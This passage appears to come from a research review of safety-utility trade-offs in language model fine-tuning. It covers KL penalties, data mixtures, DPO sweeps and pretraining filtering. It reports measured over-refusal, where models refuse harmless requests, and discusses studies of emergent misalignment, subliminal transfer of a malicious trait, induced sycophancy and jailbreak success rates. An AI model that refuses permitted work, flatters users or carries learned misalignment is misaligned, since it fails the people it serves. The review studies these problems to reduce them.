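Mixing and the KL penalty use the same samples but train towards different targets. Suppose that at one point in a sample answer, the reference model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sample uses the third word. Mixing trains the model to give that word a probability of 1, while the KL penalty trains it to keep all three probabilities as they were. With so few samples, a model can learn to reproduce the sample answers while its behaviour on other questions drifts. Azarbal and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting, and also said that some of the sample answers were not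 very aligned, only better than the answers they were paired with.

A reader of the post pointed out that the two methods should be much alike if the reference model had written the sample answers. The average loss from mixing would then be

−Σ π_ref(y) log π(y) = KL(π_ref‖π) − Σ π_ref(y) log π_ref(y).

The last term does not depend on the trained model π, so minimising this loss also minimises the KL divergence. This divergence takes the two models in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty, but it is also zero only when they match. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that the experiment was worth running. Without it, we can't rule out that the KL penalty's advantage comes largely from the quality of the targets. Another group independently found the same advantage on the same medical data, so the result itself looks solid.

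In the second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters on greatest common divisor problems. In some examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The user was always right, so the assistant always agreed. Fine-tuning improved the model's arithmetic but also made it sycophantic. They measured sycophancy as how often the model confirmed a wrong answer when it knew the right one. Their alignment data consisted of examples where the assistant corrected false claims about capital cities.

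The KL penalty did well again, as did a similar penalty on changes to the model's internal representations. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each training step that conflicts with the alignment data, had the best position on the plot. However, it has no obvious strength setting, so it gave only a single point, which doesn't show the shape of a curve. The 95% confidence intervals were wide even with six seeds per method, so the ranking of methods in this experiment is uncertain. Results varied much less between runs in the medical experiment.

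Both plots show a trade-off for every method with a strength setting, but neither shows the best achievable trade-off. In the medical experiment, training longer with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further.

How much a KL penalty reduces utility depends heavily on the task. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), the penalty stopped a model from learning any of three tiers of one test task, yet hardly affected how well a model learned to answer questions in Faroese. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), larger values of β generally reduced the drift in alignment during supervised fine-tuning of two model families. Early stopping looked less promising there, because much of the drift had already happened by the time the model learned the task. Gao and colleagues had found early stopping and the KL penalty interchangeable in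 RLHF, but this may not carry over to supervised fine-tuning.

### An almost straight sweep

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. They instructed a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be malicious, had it generate number sequences, and fine-tuned another copy on those sequences. The second copy then gave misaligned answers 29.55% of the time.

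One remedy tested was an ordinary KL penalty with weights from 0.5 to 5. The misaligned rate fell to 3.57%, while accuracy on the number task fell by 12.3 points. On average, 0.47 points of accuracy were lost per point of misalignment removed, and this ratio changed little across the sweep. On this evidence, a developer who has already removed most of the misalignment can remove more with about the same loss of accuracy per point.

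The straight line probably reflects the KL penalty more than the frontier. Liu and colleagues also tried a narrower penalty that applies only when the model drifts too far along a direction linked to the malicious trait. This cut the misaligned rate to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy, so the models with a KL penalty were probably below the frontier for much of the sweep. A KL penalty discourages every change in the model's answers, including changes the task needs, which may be why it reduced accuracy from the start.

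The trade-off curve does bend when the strength of another narrow penalty is varied. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, to find a few features that control misaligned behaviour. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad advice in fields such as finance, health and law. The training objective included a penalty for strengthening those features, weighted by λ.

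As the penalty weight λ rose, emergent misalignment fell sharply at first, then the reduction levelled off at about 90–95%. At λ = 13,000, misalignment was 93% lower than without the penalty. The model also gave the intended bad advice 4.14% less often in relative terms, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points.

Each point on the curve is an average over six fields and two seeds, which could hide bends that occur at different values of λ in different fields. The curve also applies to only one length of training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment returned despite the penalty, apparently through features or layers the penalty did not cover. A developer who chose λ from the short runs would overestimate the safety of a model trained for longer.

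### Toxicity and fluency

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained a "safety patch" for Llama-2-7B, a set of 50 learned vectors that the developer places before the user's text without changing the model's weights. The researchers first trained the patch to imitate a safer model, then used DPO to make the safer model's answers more likely relative to the original model's.

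The researchers repeated the DPO stage with β set to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. They measured safety by toxicity, using an automatic rater to score 25 responses to each prompt and then averaging the worst scores. They measured utility by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Fluent text usually has low perplexity, so lower numbers are better on both scores. The first row of the table comes from the paper's main comparison, and the last column is the exchange rate.

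| Setting | Toxicity | Perplexity | Perplexity added per 0.1 of toxicity removed, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.87 | 8.7 | – |
| β = 0.1 | about 0.24 | about 10.8 | 0.3 |
| β = 0.3 | about 0.12 | about 13.2 | 2 |
| β = 0.7 | slightly lower | above 14 | – |

The exchange rate rose about sixfold from the first step to the second. At β = 0.7, perplexity kept rising but safety improved only marginally. Arif and colleagues place the knee of the curve at β = 0.3, but with only three settings, the knee could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7.

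Toxicity also fell as β increased, which is the opposite of what we would expect. A larger β should have kept the model closer to its reference, here the toxic original, and so raised toxicity. A larger β can also make the early updates in DPO bigger, so the sweep may partly show how far each run got before training stopped. Either way, β does not give the rate at which this experiment trades utility for safety.

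Perplexity is a weak measure of text quality. In a separate test, a patch trained only against gender bias lowered toxicity to 0.05. Its perplexity was 13.2, about the same as that of the β = 0.3 patch, so it would dominate that patch on a plot of the two scores. But its text was repetitive, with a repetition score of 0.58 compared with 0.04 for the unpatched model. Arif and colleagues rightly did not count this as a gain in safety.

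### Mixing in a safer model at inference

A strength setting need not involve training. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) built AlignBeam, which combines two models at inference, meaning while they generate an answer. For the first few tokens (words or pieces of words), it mixes the next-token probabilities of the two models:

α p_safe + (1 − α) p_original.

AlignBeam starts three candidate answers by mixing the original model with a safer one, and a larger mixing weight α gives the safer model more influence. The original model then finishes the answers alone, and a judge model picks the safest. Neither model's parameters change, so varying α shows how one fixed pair of models behaves under different mixtures, but not what training with a stronger safety term would do.

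The original model was Llama-3.1-8B without safety training, and the safer one was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Both were used to choose the first six tokens. The safety score is the share of 687 harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench test sets that were refused. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard measured over-refusal. All scores are percentages.

| Mixing weight α | Harmful requests refused | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
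|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 16.6 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| 0.10 | 38.0 | 5.6 | 17.8 |
| 0.25 | 75.8 | 16.4 | 19.8 |
| 0.50 | 91.0 | 24.4 | 20.2 |
| 0.75 | 90.4 | 24.0 | 19.2 |

Whether this curve bends before α = 0.50 depends on the test of over-refusal. On XSTest, each extra point of refusal added 0.29 points of over-refusal between α = 0.10 and 0.25, and 0.53 points between 0.25 and 0.50. On OR-Bench-Hard, each extra point added 0.05 points over the first range and 0.03 over the second, so the trade-off did not get worse.

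The XSTest figures are unreliable. Over-refusal at α = 0.50 was 40.0% in the paper's main run but 24.4% in the sweep, with the same settings. That difference is almost as large as the whole rise across the sweep. XSTest also contains harmful prompts, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

Chawla and colleagues also varied the number of tokens that the two models share, with α fixed at 0.85. Sharing three tokens instead of none raised refusal of harmful requests from 27.2% to 89.1% and over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 14.7% to 22.7%, or 0.13 points of over-refusal for each point of refusal gained. Going from ten tokens to twenty added only 0.4 points of refusal but 9.2 points of over-refusal, or 23 points for each point gained. Here the bend is large enough that a good deal of measurement error would not remove it.

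Neither sweep measured ability at ordinary tasks. In separate tests on a mathematics model and a medical model, AlignBeam lowered task accuracy by only 0.4 points, but those tests used a faster version that generates one candidate answer and has no judge.

### When a stronger setting makes things worse

Some sweeps continue past the point where strengthening the safety setting is useful. *HiRoute* (2026) describes a method that trains two kinds of prompt, a coarse one shared across all categories of harm and finer ones for particular categories. The strength setting is the ratio of coarse updates to fine ones. Raising it from 1:3 to 2:1 increased average safety from 75.0% to 93.2%, while average helpfulness stayed at 7.4. At 3:1, safety rose by another 0.7 percentage points, but helpfulness fell to 6.3.

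This is the sharpest bend among these sweeps. The first 18 points of safety did not reduce average helpfulness, so only the 2:1 and 3:1 models are on the measured frontier. At ratios below 2:1, the researchers gave the coarse prompt too little training.

*BSO* (2026) tested eight values of a safety penalty C, from 5 to 50, and got the best combination of scores at 30. From 40 upwards, the harmlessness score fell, so the trade-off curve bends back. Increasing the weight on safety in a correctly optimised weighted sum can't select a less safe model, so either training failed to find the best model at high C, or the penalty rewarded something other than the harmlessness that the researchers measured.

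*MOSAIC* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem on Llama-3.1-8B. The model kept resisting a high share of attacks as λ increased, but over-refusal was lowest for λ between 0.8 and 1.2 and higher on either side. The model handled prompts near the boundary erratically when λ was too small and treated harmless prompts as violations when it was too large. A developer could therefore reduce over-refusal by raising λ from a small value, with no loss of safety.

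### Changing the objective and the amount of training

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives, each at a single strength, and varied the amount of training from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It measured safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that worked when combined with one of five jailbreaks, so a lower rate is safer.

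Three of the objectives were supervised fine-tuning, DPO and supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty. ORPO adds a term to supervised fine-tuning that favours safe answers over unsafe ones. Conditional fine-tuning labels the training examples as safe or unsafe, so that a developer can later ask for safe answers. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half the training prompts, in the hope that the model will misbehave only when asked.

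At 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the objectives differed in task accuracy but hardly at all in safety. Their safety diverged at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, where attack success rose most steeply for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The pattern was similar across five models. With little training, scores depended mainly on the model, but by 400,000 tokens the objective had begun to matter more.

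At 800,000 tokens, inoculation prompting reached 73.5% accuracy with an attack success rate of 9.3%, and ORPO reached 60.0% accuracy with an attack success rate of 8.7%. Neither dominates the other, but choosing ORPO would lower accuracy by 13.5 points and the attack success rate by only 0.6 points, a difference that is small relative to the uncertainty in the paper's attack success rates.

The averages across all training budgets give weaker support to the claim that the objective drives safety. The clearest result is ORPO's advantage on GSM8K, where its average attack success rate was 6.8%, compared with 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning, 10.1% for inoculation prompting and 11.5% for the KL penalty, with margins of error of 1.0 to 1.6 points. The KL penalty did worst on GSM8K even though Vennemeyer and colleagues describe it as slowing the growth in vulnerability. On the other three datasets,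 every objective averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of at least 1.7 points.

The methods rank differently on a second safety score, with which Vennemeyer and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers matched narcissistic, psychopathic and manipulative personalities. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting all increased the match at large budgets, while ORPO and the KL penalty caused no significant change.

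The experiment fixed the KL penalty's coefficient at 0.001 and the weight of ORPO's safety term at 0.05. A stronger KL penalty might have protected better against jailbreaks, and a weaker ORPO term might have preserved more accuracy. The experiment therefore compares six particular recipes at several stages of training, and their order could change with different strengths.

### Where the gains level off

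Safety can stop rising as a developer turns up a setting even if the trade-off with helpfulness has not worsened. In AlignBeam, refusal and over-refusal both levelled off at about α = 0.50, and more mixing produced models that behaved almost the same on both measures. In HiRoute, safety levelled off while helpfulness fell, so each further gain in safety required a larger loss of helpfulness.

| Sweep | Where safety levels off | Utility beyond that point | Possible causes |
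|---|---|---|---|
| Arif and colleagues, β | toxicity of about 0.12 | keeps falling | little toxicity left; a patch too small to do more |
| Chawla and colleagues, α | 91% refused | barely changes | the safer model's own refusal habits |
| Chawla and colleagues, shared tokens | about 93% refused | falls | opening words already settle most refusals |
| *HiRoute*, update ratio | 93% safe | falls | too little training for the fine prompts |
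| Ustaomeroglu and Qu, λ | 90–95% less misalignment | falls moderately | misalignment through features outside the penalty |
| Liu and colleagues, KL weight | no clear levelling | falls steadily | a penalty on useful and harmful changes alike |

Most of these sweeps level off near the safe end of the scale, where scores have little room to improve. Some of the other causes can be tested. Arif and colleagues doubled the length of their patch at β = 0.1, and toxicity fell from about 0.24 to 0.14, so the size of the patch was limiting safety at that setting. Chawla and colleagues replaced the safer helper model with a version that had no safety training, and refusals on AdvBench fell from 94.4% to 69.4%, so the choice of helper model partly determines where safety levels off in that system.

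A developer who finds a bend can run similar checks before concluding that safety conflicts with the task. If longer training, a larger patch or a narrower penalty moves the bend, it came from the method. A real conflict is more likely if the bend stays in place after all three changes and also appears on a harder safety test.

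## Experiments that vary the training data or its order

Developers can also move a model along a safety-utility frontier by changing the training data, without adding a penalty to the objective. They usually vary the share of safety examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. They can also change which safety examples they use, when in training they introduce them, and how much hazardous text they remove before pretraining.

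### How a share of data acts like a penalty

Suppose a fraction p of the fine-tuning examples are safety examples and the rest are task examples. If L_safety and L_task are the average losses on the two kinds, training minimises

(1 − p) L_task + p L_safety.

Dividing by 1 − p does not change which model is best, so this is the same as minimising

L_task + λ L_safety, with λ = p/(1 − p).

Equal increases in the share of safety data therefore raise the penalty strength λ by unequal amounts. Going from no safety data to 10% raises λ from 0 to 0.11, while going from 80% to 90% raises it from 4 to 9.

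Equal increases in the share of safety data need not produce equal gains in safety either. In the earlier example with a single prompt, 90% of the responses in the task data complied, as did 10% of those in the safety data. With a share p of safety data, the best model complies at a rate of 0.9 − 0.8p, so each extra percentage point of safety data lowers compliance by 0.8 percentage points. But real safety data cover many prompts, and a model generalises from some to others, so a few hundred refusals may teach it to refuse most kinds of harmful request. Further examples would then add little safety, and might mainly make the model refuse requests that only look harmful.

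### Early experiments

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's second family of open language models, describes an early experiment that varied the amount of safety data. Meta trained each model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, then scored the models' answers with one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose substantially and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

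The rate of false refusals rose from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. On ordinary prompts, it never exceeded about 0.05%.

The paper also shows how the answers to single prompts changed. One user asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast:

| Safety data used | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
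|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Going from 10% to 25% added about 15,000 examples and raised the safety score by 0.73, because the model began to decline the request and offer milder jokes. The next 75,000 examples raised the score by only 0.02 and lowered helpfulness by 0.10.

Responses to other prompts changed at other points. When a user called pineapple on pizza "an abomination" and suggested going out for a slice, the model played along until Meta trained it on all the safety data. Then it objected to the word, and its helpfulness score fell from 0.81 to 0.04. Meta picked these prompts as illustrations, so they don't give the shape of the average curve, but they show how a smooth average can be made up of sudden changes in responses to individual prompts.

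In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two LLaMA models and a Falcon model on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus only 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially.

Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The smaller LLaMA model scored 77.16% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, without safety data and 77.09% with 2,000 safety examples. But with 2,000 examples it gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest. The sweep therefore shows almost no trade-off when utility is measured with BoolQ, but a steep one when it is measured with XSTest.

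The share of safety data that suits one model may not suit another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models with 8 billion parameters needed a larger share than models with 70 billion to become comparably safe.

### Five models in Arabic

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, looked for good training data mixtures for five models that can answer in Arabic. They did 130 training runs and tested the models on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts. The safety score is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses.

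Training on refusals alone quickly made all five models refuse nearly everything. Three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, or about 320 examples, and the other two did so within 30 steps. Adding ordinary helpful examples made the models selective again. Trained on their best mixtures, the models refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of harmless ones.

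The results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentages, show how unequal the steps were:

| Refusals in the training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Over-refusal added per point of safety gained, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.9 | 8.3 | – |
| 5% | 92.0 | 18.8 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 95.8 | 27.8 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 96.0 | 30.6 | 12 |

The first 5% of refusals raised the safety score by 22 points, and the next 15% raised it by less than four. The last exchange rate is unreliable because the safety gain of 0.2 points is well within sampling error, but the bend between the first two steps is too large to be noise.

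Adding refusals to the training data did not always involve a trade-off. After training on 5% refusals, ALLaM, an Arabic-centred model, refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than before, so the original model was below the frontier. The version trained on 10% refusals dominated those trained on 20% or more.

Zbib and colleagues also calculated that raising the required safety score from 90% to 95% would increase over-refusal by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points in four of the models. No version of the fifth reached 95%. The 23.4-point increase, for ALLaM, probably overstates the trade-off, because one version just missed the 95% target while refusing only 24.3% of harmless prompts. It refused 94.8% of harmful prompts. The only version that met the target refused 98.2% of harmful prompts and 39.9% of harmless ones.

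Training length mattered as much as the data mixture. With refusals fixed at 30% of the data, ALLaM's over-refusal fell from 39.9% at an early checkpoint to 19.5% at a later one, and its safety score fell from 98.2% to 92.4%. This shift was larger than the one from cutting the refusal share from 30% to 5%. The runs also differed in how many examples each model saw, so the sweep does not isolate the effect of the refusal share.

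The evidence on order is weaker. *Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery*, the study's abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, lists ordering among the things a developer must tune carefully, but the full paper reports no benefit from it. Random order gave the widest gap between the two refusal rates in 4 of 15 comparisons, about as often as expected by chance with four orderings. The training software also reshuffled the examples by default, so the models may not have been trained on them in the intended order.

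### Which safety examples

The number of safety examples and their share of the training mixture can have different effects. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, increased the harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 but kept the amount of general data the same. The general data's share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring that share fixed most of the problem, even though all the new refusals stayed in the training data.

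General data can also dilute safety training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones. Adding more general data preserved more of the models' general abilities but reduced the safety gain, as λ = p/(1 − p) would predict.

More safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into training on mathematics problems. A small number of examples from the Aegis dataset sharply reduced the success rate of attacks, but adding more sometimes raised it again. Models became less safe as the share of examples from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, increased. The paper suggests that the BeaverTails examples were noisy and that the selected Aegis examples covered too few kinds of risk.

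Narrow data can have broad effects, though. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. Unsafe answers across a wider set of subjects fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

The wording of safety examples can improve the trade-off. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on explanations of why a request was harmful made fewer false refusals than models trained on statements of refusal, at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) kept the safety data and raised the proportion of examples containing a reflection step from 0 to 100%. False refusals fell steadily, while safety and general performance did not change. This moved the model towards the frontier rather than along it, so a curve traced with one style of refusal may lie well below the best trade-off achievable with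 the same amount of data.

### Safety training before or after helpfulness training

Benjamin Plaut's *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* tests training order more carefully. It uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent uses simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a drug but doesn't specify the new dose. A safe agent would check with someone instead of guessing the dose and updating the record.

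A language model grades each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut removed every reference to safety from the instructions for grading helpfulness. The two scores were then almost uncorrelated among the attempts used for training (R² = 0.01), so the grading did not build in a trade-off.

To make the training data, Plaut had 27 models attempt every task and paired attempts whose scores differed by at least two points. Plaut then used DPO to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one and then the other (in both orders), or on the average of the two scores. In the two-stage runs, the model from the first stage became the reference model for the second.

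Each configuration used two values of β and three random seeds, and the seed also determined which half of the tasks was held out for testing. Two models served as graders. Each agent trained on one grader's scores and was tested with the other, so it could not do well just by exploiting scoring patterns specific to one grader.

Averaged over the four models, both graders and all seeds, the scores were:

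| Training | Safety, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness, β = 0.05 | Safety, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1.35 | 2.22 | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 | 1.46 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 | 2.18 | 1.69 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 | 2.05 | 1.83 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 | 2.12 | 1.70 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 | 1.97 | 1.71 |

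Plaut measured how much of the safety training survived later helpfulness training with

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only).

At β = 0.05 this is (2.24 − 1.48)/(2.39 − 1.48), or about 84%. The average at β = 0.1 was also 84%, and individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. But when safety training came second, only 11% of the difference in helpfulness remained at β = 0.05, and 4% at β = 0.1.

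The persistence may have more to do with the helpfulness training than with safety. Helpfulness training alone did not make the original models more helpful on average, although several models in the training data scored well above them. If that training was weak, it would leave most earlier safety training intact regardless of the order. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective overall but has not ruled it out. When applied after safety training, it did raise helpfulness from 1.48 to 1.62 at β = 0.05.

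Refusals of harmful requests are often less durable. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models on harmless data. The general instructions in Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs that used LoRA and raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 points. Data for specific tasks mostly changed compliance by only a few points, though mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. These results don't contradict Plaut's, because most of the tasks given to Plaut's agents called for caution instead of refusal.

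### What the straight line could mean

All of Plaut's configurations lay near the falling straight line described earlier (R² = 0.77). If that line is the frontier, each extra point of safety reduces helpfulness by the same amount throughout the range tested, so there is no knee to suggest a stopping point. Compared with the original models, the configurations that included safety training lost about 0.55 to 0.8 points of helpfulness per point of safety gained.

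However, a line fitted to all the configurations includes dominated models, so it only approximates the frontier. In the table, safety training alone at β = 0.1 dominates training on both goals at β = 0.05. The outer edge of the averages bends slightly. Moving from helpfulness training alone at β = 0.05 to safety then helpfulness at β = 0.1 loses about 0.7 points of helpfulness per point of safety gained, and moving from there to safety training alone at β = 0.05 loses about 1. This would indicate mildly diminishing returns, though differences this small may be noise.

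Training could also produce a straight line if it only changes how often an agent holds back, because the agent's average scores would then move as they do for a mixture of two models. Agents that complete a task directly but unsafely typically score 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. Agents that refuse outright score 3 and 0, and those that stop to offer the user clear options score 3 and 2. Replacing unsafe actions only with refusals would therefore lose at least 1 point of helpfulness per point of safety gained, while replacing them only with offers of options would lose at most 0.5. The observed rates mostly fall between these two rates, as they would if the agents learned some of each behavior.

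On this reading, the line reflects what the agents failed to learn. An agent can score 3 on both measures by using its tools to find a safe approach and then acting. Training on both goals at once should have favoured such attempts, but it gave only another point near the line. However, that run used only about 2,100 or 3,600 pairs, depending on the grader, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for the single-goal runs. Plaut compensated with three passes through the data instead of one, but repetition can't replace the missing variety.

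DPO itself may also be the cause, or the small models may not be capable enough to find safe approaches. GPT-5.1, which Plaut tested without further training, scored 2.54 on helpfulness and 2.35 on safety, averaged over the two graders. Only one row in the table has a higher safety score, 2.39, and its helpfulness score is 1.48. The line is therefore not a limit on agents in general.

### Filtering hazardous text before pretraining

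Filtering the pretraining data can keep a model from acquiring some knowledge, whereas fine-tuning mostly changes how the model uses what it knows. The threshold for discarding a document sets the filter's strength. A stricter threshold removes more hazardous text, but also more harmless text that resembles it.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic traced such a curve in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a classifier to score each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then removed documents that scored above various thresholds and trained new models from scratch. They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, where a lower score is safer, and plotted that score against five utility scores: prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and harmless chemistry and biology.

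Four of the five curves showed little or no loss of utility as hazardous knowledge fell. The mathematics results were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. At the threshold the researchers highlight, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in any utility score. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance.

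That gain sacrificed little utility, but it was modest, since two-thirds of the advantage remained. The comparison replaced the discarded documents with others from a larger pool. A developer with no spare data would also lose some training text, and the curves don't include that loss.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that removing individual tokens from the training data gave a better trade-off than removing whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the nearby subject to preserve. They trained models with 521 million parameters at filtering thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more biology, so its curve lay above the curve for document filtering.

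Equal amounts of filtering can have very unequal effects. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models after removing nested sets of viral proteins from the data. The smallest set held proteins from human-infecting viruses, and the largest held all viral proteins and their close relatives. Most of the damage to the models' predictions about viruses was on proteins from human-infecting viruses. In the largest model with all viral proteins removed, retroviruses alone accounted for about 77.5% of the damage. Predictions of non-viral sequences hardly changed.

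Fine-tuning on the missing proteins easily undid the protection, restoring the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The protection from filtering can last longer in text models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning intended to restore the hazardous knowledge.

Filtering works less well on behaviour than on knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes from existing studies that removing an entire scientific field from the training data can give lasting protection, while filtering out simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found a similar limit in image generators. Filtering out unsafe images barely affected quality, but models trained on no images the filter could detect as unsafe still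 produced unsafe pictures, in one case 23.1% of the time. The paper attributes this to models' ability to combine harmless images into a harmful one, which a stricter filtering threshold would not prevent.

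## Training methods reported to improve both scores

Many papers describe a training method that makes a model both safer and more useful than an older method does. If the older method could not have produced such a model at any setting, the new method has moved the measured frontier outward. But the researchers may have tuned the older method badly, or the new model may be another point on the older method's curve.

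### How to tell whether the frontier has moved

Suppose an old method, run at its usual settings, produces a model with a safety score of 85 and a utility score of 70. A new method produces a model with scores of 88 and 74, which is higher on both. A researcher then reruns the old method with a lower learning rate and several penalty strengths, and gets models with safety and utility scores of (82, 80), (89, 75) and (93, 68). The second of these beats the new method's model on both scores, so the new method has not reached a combination of safety and utility that the old one can't.

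To compare a new method fairly with an old one, researchers need to sweep the settings of both, score them on the same axes, and put equal effort into tuning them. The frontier has moved if the new curve lies above the old one, at least over some range of safety scores. Beating a single old model is enough only if that model is already on the old method's best curve, and nobody knows whether it is without a sweep. Equal tuning matters partly because scores are noisy, so the best of 14 runs will usually look better than a single run even when the two methods are equally good.

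### Removing the part of an update that harms other abilities

Each training step changes the model's parameters θ by a small amount Δ. If a loss L has gradient g, the direction in which L rises fastest, then

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ.

When Δ is at right angles to g, the last term is zero and the loss hardly changes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use this fact to protect general abilities during safety training. Their method, OGPSA, computes gradients on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers and turns them into protected directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. It then subtracts from each safety gradient the part that lies along them:

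g_safe − Σ (g_safe·uⱼ) uⱼ.

If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the projected gradient is (0, 4). A step along the full gradient reduces the safety loss at a rate of 3² + 4² = 25, compared with 16 for the projected step. Projection therefore slows immediate progress on safety by 36%, but leaves the protected loss almost unchanged. In Young's theory, the lost share is the tax rate τ. OGPSA subtracts the overlap whatever its sign, so it also discards changes that would have helped both goals.

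The protected directions shift as the model changes, so Sun and colleagues recompute them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO. The table shows average scores on their four safety tests and on their six tests of general ability.

| Method | Average safety | Average general ability |
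|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Standard training | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| With weight averaging | 77.6 | 54.5 |
| With LoRA | 89.2 | 42.9 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 |
| With OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 |

The largest gain in points was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a minimum word count. Standard training lowered the score from 64.33% to 51.94%, compared with 63.96% after OGPSA. Average safety was slightly lower with OGPSA than with standard training, so neither model was better on both safety and utility. Across two models and three training recipes, OGPSA had higher average safety and utility than standard training in four of six comparisons. In the other two, it scored up to 2.3 points lower on safety.

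Sun and colleagues also report an average percentage gain over the starting model, which rose from 34.0% to 42.7%. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accounts for 7.5 points of that rise. Accuracy on it increased only from 0.53% to 3.03%, but this was a large percentage gain because the starting accuracy was so low. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual benchmarks.

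The comparison does not fully pass the test, because each rival method has only one reported setting. Still, the gap would be hard to close by tuning. The model with averaged weights would have to gain ten points of safety and a little general ability, but giving more weight to the safety-trained model would normally raise safety and lower general ability. Over-refusal is a larger worry. The safety examples taught the model to refuse, and three of the four safety tests counted refusals, but none of the ten tests directly measured refusals of harmless requests.

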